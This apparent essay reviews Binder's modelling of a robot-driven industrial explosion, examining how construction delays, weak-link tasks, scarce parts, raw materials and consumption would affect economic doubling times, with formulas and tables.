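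In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1% of American output now. Construction would rise from 5% to 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 7%.

### Growth with a delay

So far, we have assumed that every new machine starts work as soon as it is finished. In practice, a factory under construction ties up steel, concrete and equipment for months or years before it makes anything.

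Let a be the growth rate without any delay, and L the number of years between an investment and the start of production. The capacity that opens today comes from what the economy produced L years ago, when it was smaller. If the economy grows at a rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(gL), where e is about 2.718. Therefore

g = a / e^(gL), or g·e^(gL) = a

For an economy that would double in one year without delay, a is 0.69. A two-year delay lengthens the doubling time to two years. At that pace, the factories opening today were started when the economy was half its present size, so capacity grows at half the rate it would without a delay, which is the rate that doubles it in two years. This economy always has as much capital under construction as in use.

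| Delay | Would double in 1 year | Would double in 6 months | Would double in 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 year | 6 months | 1 month |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 12 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 16 months | 8 months |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 20 months | 11 months |

The machines in the last column reproduce 12 times as fast as those in the first, but with a one-year delay the economy grows less than four times as fast. When the delay is long compared with the doubling time, further improvements to the machines add less and less to growth, and faster construction adds more. To reach the doubling time of seven or eight months implied by *AI 2027* with a one-year delay, an economy would have to be capable of doubling in two and a half months without the delay.

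The delay in the formula is only about half the construction time, because builders install materials and machines gradually rather than all at the start. A factory that takes two years to build therefore has a delay of roughly one year. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish one in three to six months.

His full model gives buildings and equipment separate delays. These results assume that plants run around the clock:

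| Delay for buildings | Delay for equipment | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 5 weeks | 1.1 years |
| 1 year | 3 months | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 6 months | 1.5 years |

With construction delays alone, the doubling time therefore stays well under two years, as Binder says. With short delays and more expensive mining and energy, he gets 1.2 years for plants that run around the clock and 1.5 years for plants that run at current hours.

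Binder leaves out the backlogs for turbines and transformers because, he argues in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, they reflect the length of the queue and not the time needed to build the item. This is reasonable for an economy in steady growth, where turbine makers expand as fast as their customers. During a build-up, however, a queue for one part can leave everything around it idle. If a site has an average delay of six months and the finished factory then waits another year for its transformer, the delay for everything on the site rises to 18 months. If every site had this problem, an economy that could double in one year without delays would take 1.8 years, compared with 1.3 years under the six-month delay. AI planners could avoid some of this waiting by ordering the transformer long before laying the foundations.

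### The first few years

The two-industry economy started with all its machines in industries that contribute to growth. Suppose instead that 255 of the 300 machines can only make consumer goods, while 30 are in machine shops and 15 in steelworks. The number of machines in those two industries still grows at the same rate, but in the first year this adds only 14% to the total stock. The total stock takes about three years to double, one and a half years to double again, and 1.2 years to double a third time.

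This also explains how forecasts of very different growth rates could both be right. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* could double in less than a year while the national economy took several years, because the zones would start small. A government that needs weapons soon cares how much the zones can make, and a small sector may still make little after doubling twice.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition for 71 sectors of the American economy. It begins on the day robots can do every job, and assumes that a planner invests in the best possible order without letting consumption fall. Machinery and metal production double within months, because the country makes so little of them now. Construction takes longer, and electricity and other utilities take the longest, since they already make up a large part of the economy and power plants are expensive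 to build.

Because every industry needs energy, Binder uses the output of utilities to measure the whole economy. At current operating hours, this output doubles in 4.3 years. If all plants run around the clock and nothing delays construction, it doubles in 2.4 years. Realistic delays raise this to about four years. In the next table, plants also run around the clock, but the economy can invest only a limited share of its output.

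| Delay for all new capacity | First doubling, investing up to 50% | Second doubling, investing up to 50% | First doubling, investing up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years | 6.7 years |

When the economy invests up to half of its output, a one-year delay adds more than three years to the first doubling but only about eight months to the second. This is probably because the economy must first expand its machinery makers before it can equip many power plants, and each of these early steps adds its own delay. Shorter construction times therefore help most at the start, when robot crews would have the least experience.

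Binder expects machine tools to be scarce at first, as they were in 1940. Investors would bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, and prices of physical goods would rise. Factories with spare capacity would increase production, and more people might work in factories than before. In his model, investing more than about 70% of output does not speed up growth any further, because the makers of capital goods cannot expand any faster.

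Converting existing plants helps surprisingly little. Binder let the planner dismantle or repurpose any of the country's $50 trillion in buildings and equipment, and this sped up the first doubling by a few months at most. Much of that capital is housing, and most of the rest makes things that people need. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods also made almost no difference, because they are less than 2% of consumption. This is evidence against using the conversion of car plants in the Second World War as a model for a whole economy. It applies less to robots, which a converted car plant could assemble, but robots are not the main limit in the model. Their number passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

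The model could overestimate the speed of growth because it leaves out the time investors would need to change their plans and robots would need to learn construction. But it could also underestimate it, since the economy may already have shifted toward making machines by the time robots can do every job.

### Tasks that still need people

Binder assumes that robots can do every job in physical production. Many economists instead expect some tasks, which they call weak links, to keep limiting output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which every task is essential. If machines did 95% of the tasks in unlimited amounts, output would rise considerably but stay finite. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improved at the remaining 5%.

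Binder replies that workers who lose their jobs to machines can move to the tasks that remain. If people still have to do one task in 20, the whole workforce can move to that task, and output can grow 20-fold before more workers are needed. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

The size of the gain depends on whether workers can move, and on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and their formula for the gain keeps the output of the remaining tasks constant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for AI research that lets everyone move:

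largest possible gain = (1 / share of tasks that need people)^(1 / (1 − elasticity))

If 5% of tasks need people, the two approaches give very different results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay where they are | Everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder is right that a few remaining tasks leave room for enormous growth, provided that people can learn them, which takes time. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building. Former office workers would need training to do that job, and even doubling the intake of apprentices would increase the number of electricians only slowly. AI guidance and prefabrication could ease the shortage, but in the first years, having too few skilled people could still keep output far below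 the 20-fold limit. Some of Jones and Tonetti's other examples, such as teaching kindergarten and playing professional sports, would not delay a factory.

A task that every product needs and no robot can ever do would eventually stop the growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that one such physical task is enough to keep human labor as the limit, even with unlimited computing power. But a 20-fold rise is more than four doublings, so that limit would not affect the first few years.

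Jones and Tonetti agree with Binder that growth would explode once machines can do everything, but in their simulations this happens much later. If automation continues as it has in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. These dates extend past trends, and Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over. The simulations do not test what would happen if AI could do all mental work by 2028.

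Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Binder's calculation begins after that point. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood".

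### Scarce parts inside broad averages

Even dividing the economy into hundreds of industries does not show every scarce part. The transition model is coarser, with a single machinery sector that covers products as different as tractors and precision grinders. When machinery output doubles within months, the model assumes that this sector can make whichever machines the economy needs.

Suppose a build-up suddenly needs ten times as many precision grinders as the country makes. Grinder makers will take 3.3 years to catch up if they can double their output every year, or 1.7 years if they can double it every six months. GE Vernova's plans imply that gas turbine output will double in about seven years, and a tenfold increase at that pace would take 23 years. Planners would presumably choose solar panels instead, so the average for power equipment would be a better guide than the turbine figure.

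Computer chips may be a harder case, because every robot needs them. One commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could become the main bottleneck, though perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replied that chip factories are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that the industry could compensate for long lead times by expanding. He conceded that he might have missed a bottleneck within a larger sector. Another commenter said that production of older kinds of chips may be much easier to expand.

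A shortage of one part delays growth until manufacturers make enough of it or engineers design around it. It would stop growth only if neither was possible. Forethought adds a similar caveat to its own estimate, noting that slow improvement in one type of equipment could hold back the rest.

### Production methods from 2017

Binder's tables describe how American factories worked in 2017, when labor was expensive, and he considers it cautious to rely on them. In the third part of his series, he removes costs that exist only because people work in factories and offices, such as office buildings, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. With fast construction, this change alone shortens the doubling time to about nine and a half months.

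Cheap robot labor might also make older production methods worth using again. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. Binder finds that the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with equipment. He estimates that the economy could double every four to eight months if it could choose among old and new methods, managed every plant better, and built cheaper equipment that wore out sooner.

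Removing the offices is the best supported of these changes. The others depend on rough estimates, and nobody has tried to run 1940s production methods with robots. They would also do little in the first year of a mobilization, because existing factories would still have the same equipment.

Raw materials, by contrast, would slow growth. According to Binder, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Before any construction delays, switching to solar power with batteries would raise the doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5, and switching to nuclear power would raise it to 1.4. The solar figure is too optimistic because it assumes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder has since agreed is not enough. Metals matter much less. Copper mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton as ores got poorer, but mining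 is only about 1% of output. Engineers could also replace copper with aluminum, though motors and transformers would then be somewhat larger.

Consumers and governments could also slow growth. Binder estimates that the economy would double every 20 months if people consumed half of what it made. He expects regulation to delay the use of robots but not to prevent it for long, because a state or country that allowed them would soon be much richer than one that did not. To stop the growth entirely, the United States and China would both have to forbid it and then keep every other country from building or importing the robots.
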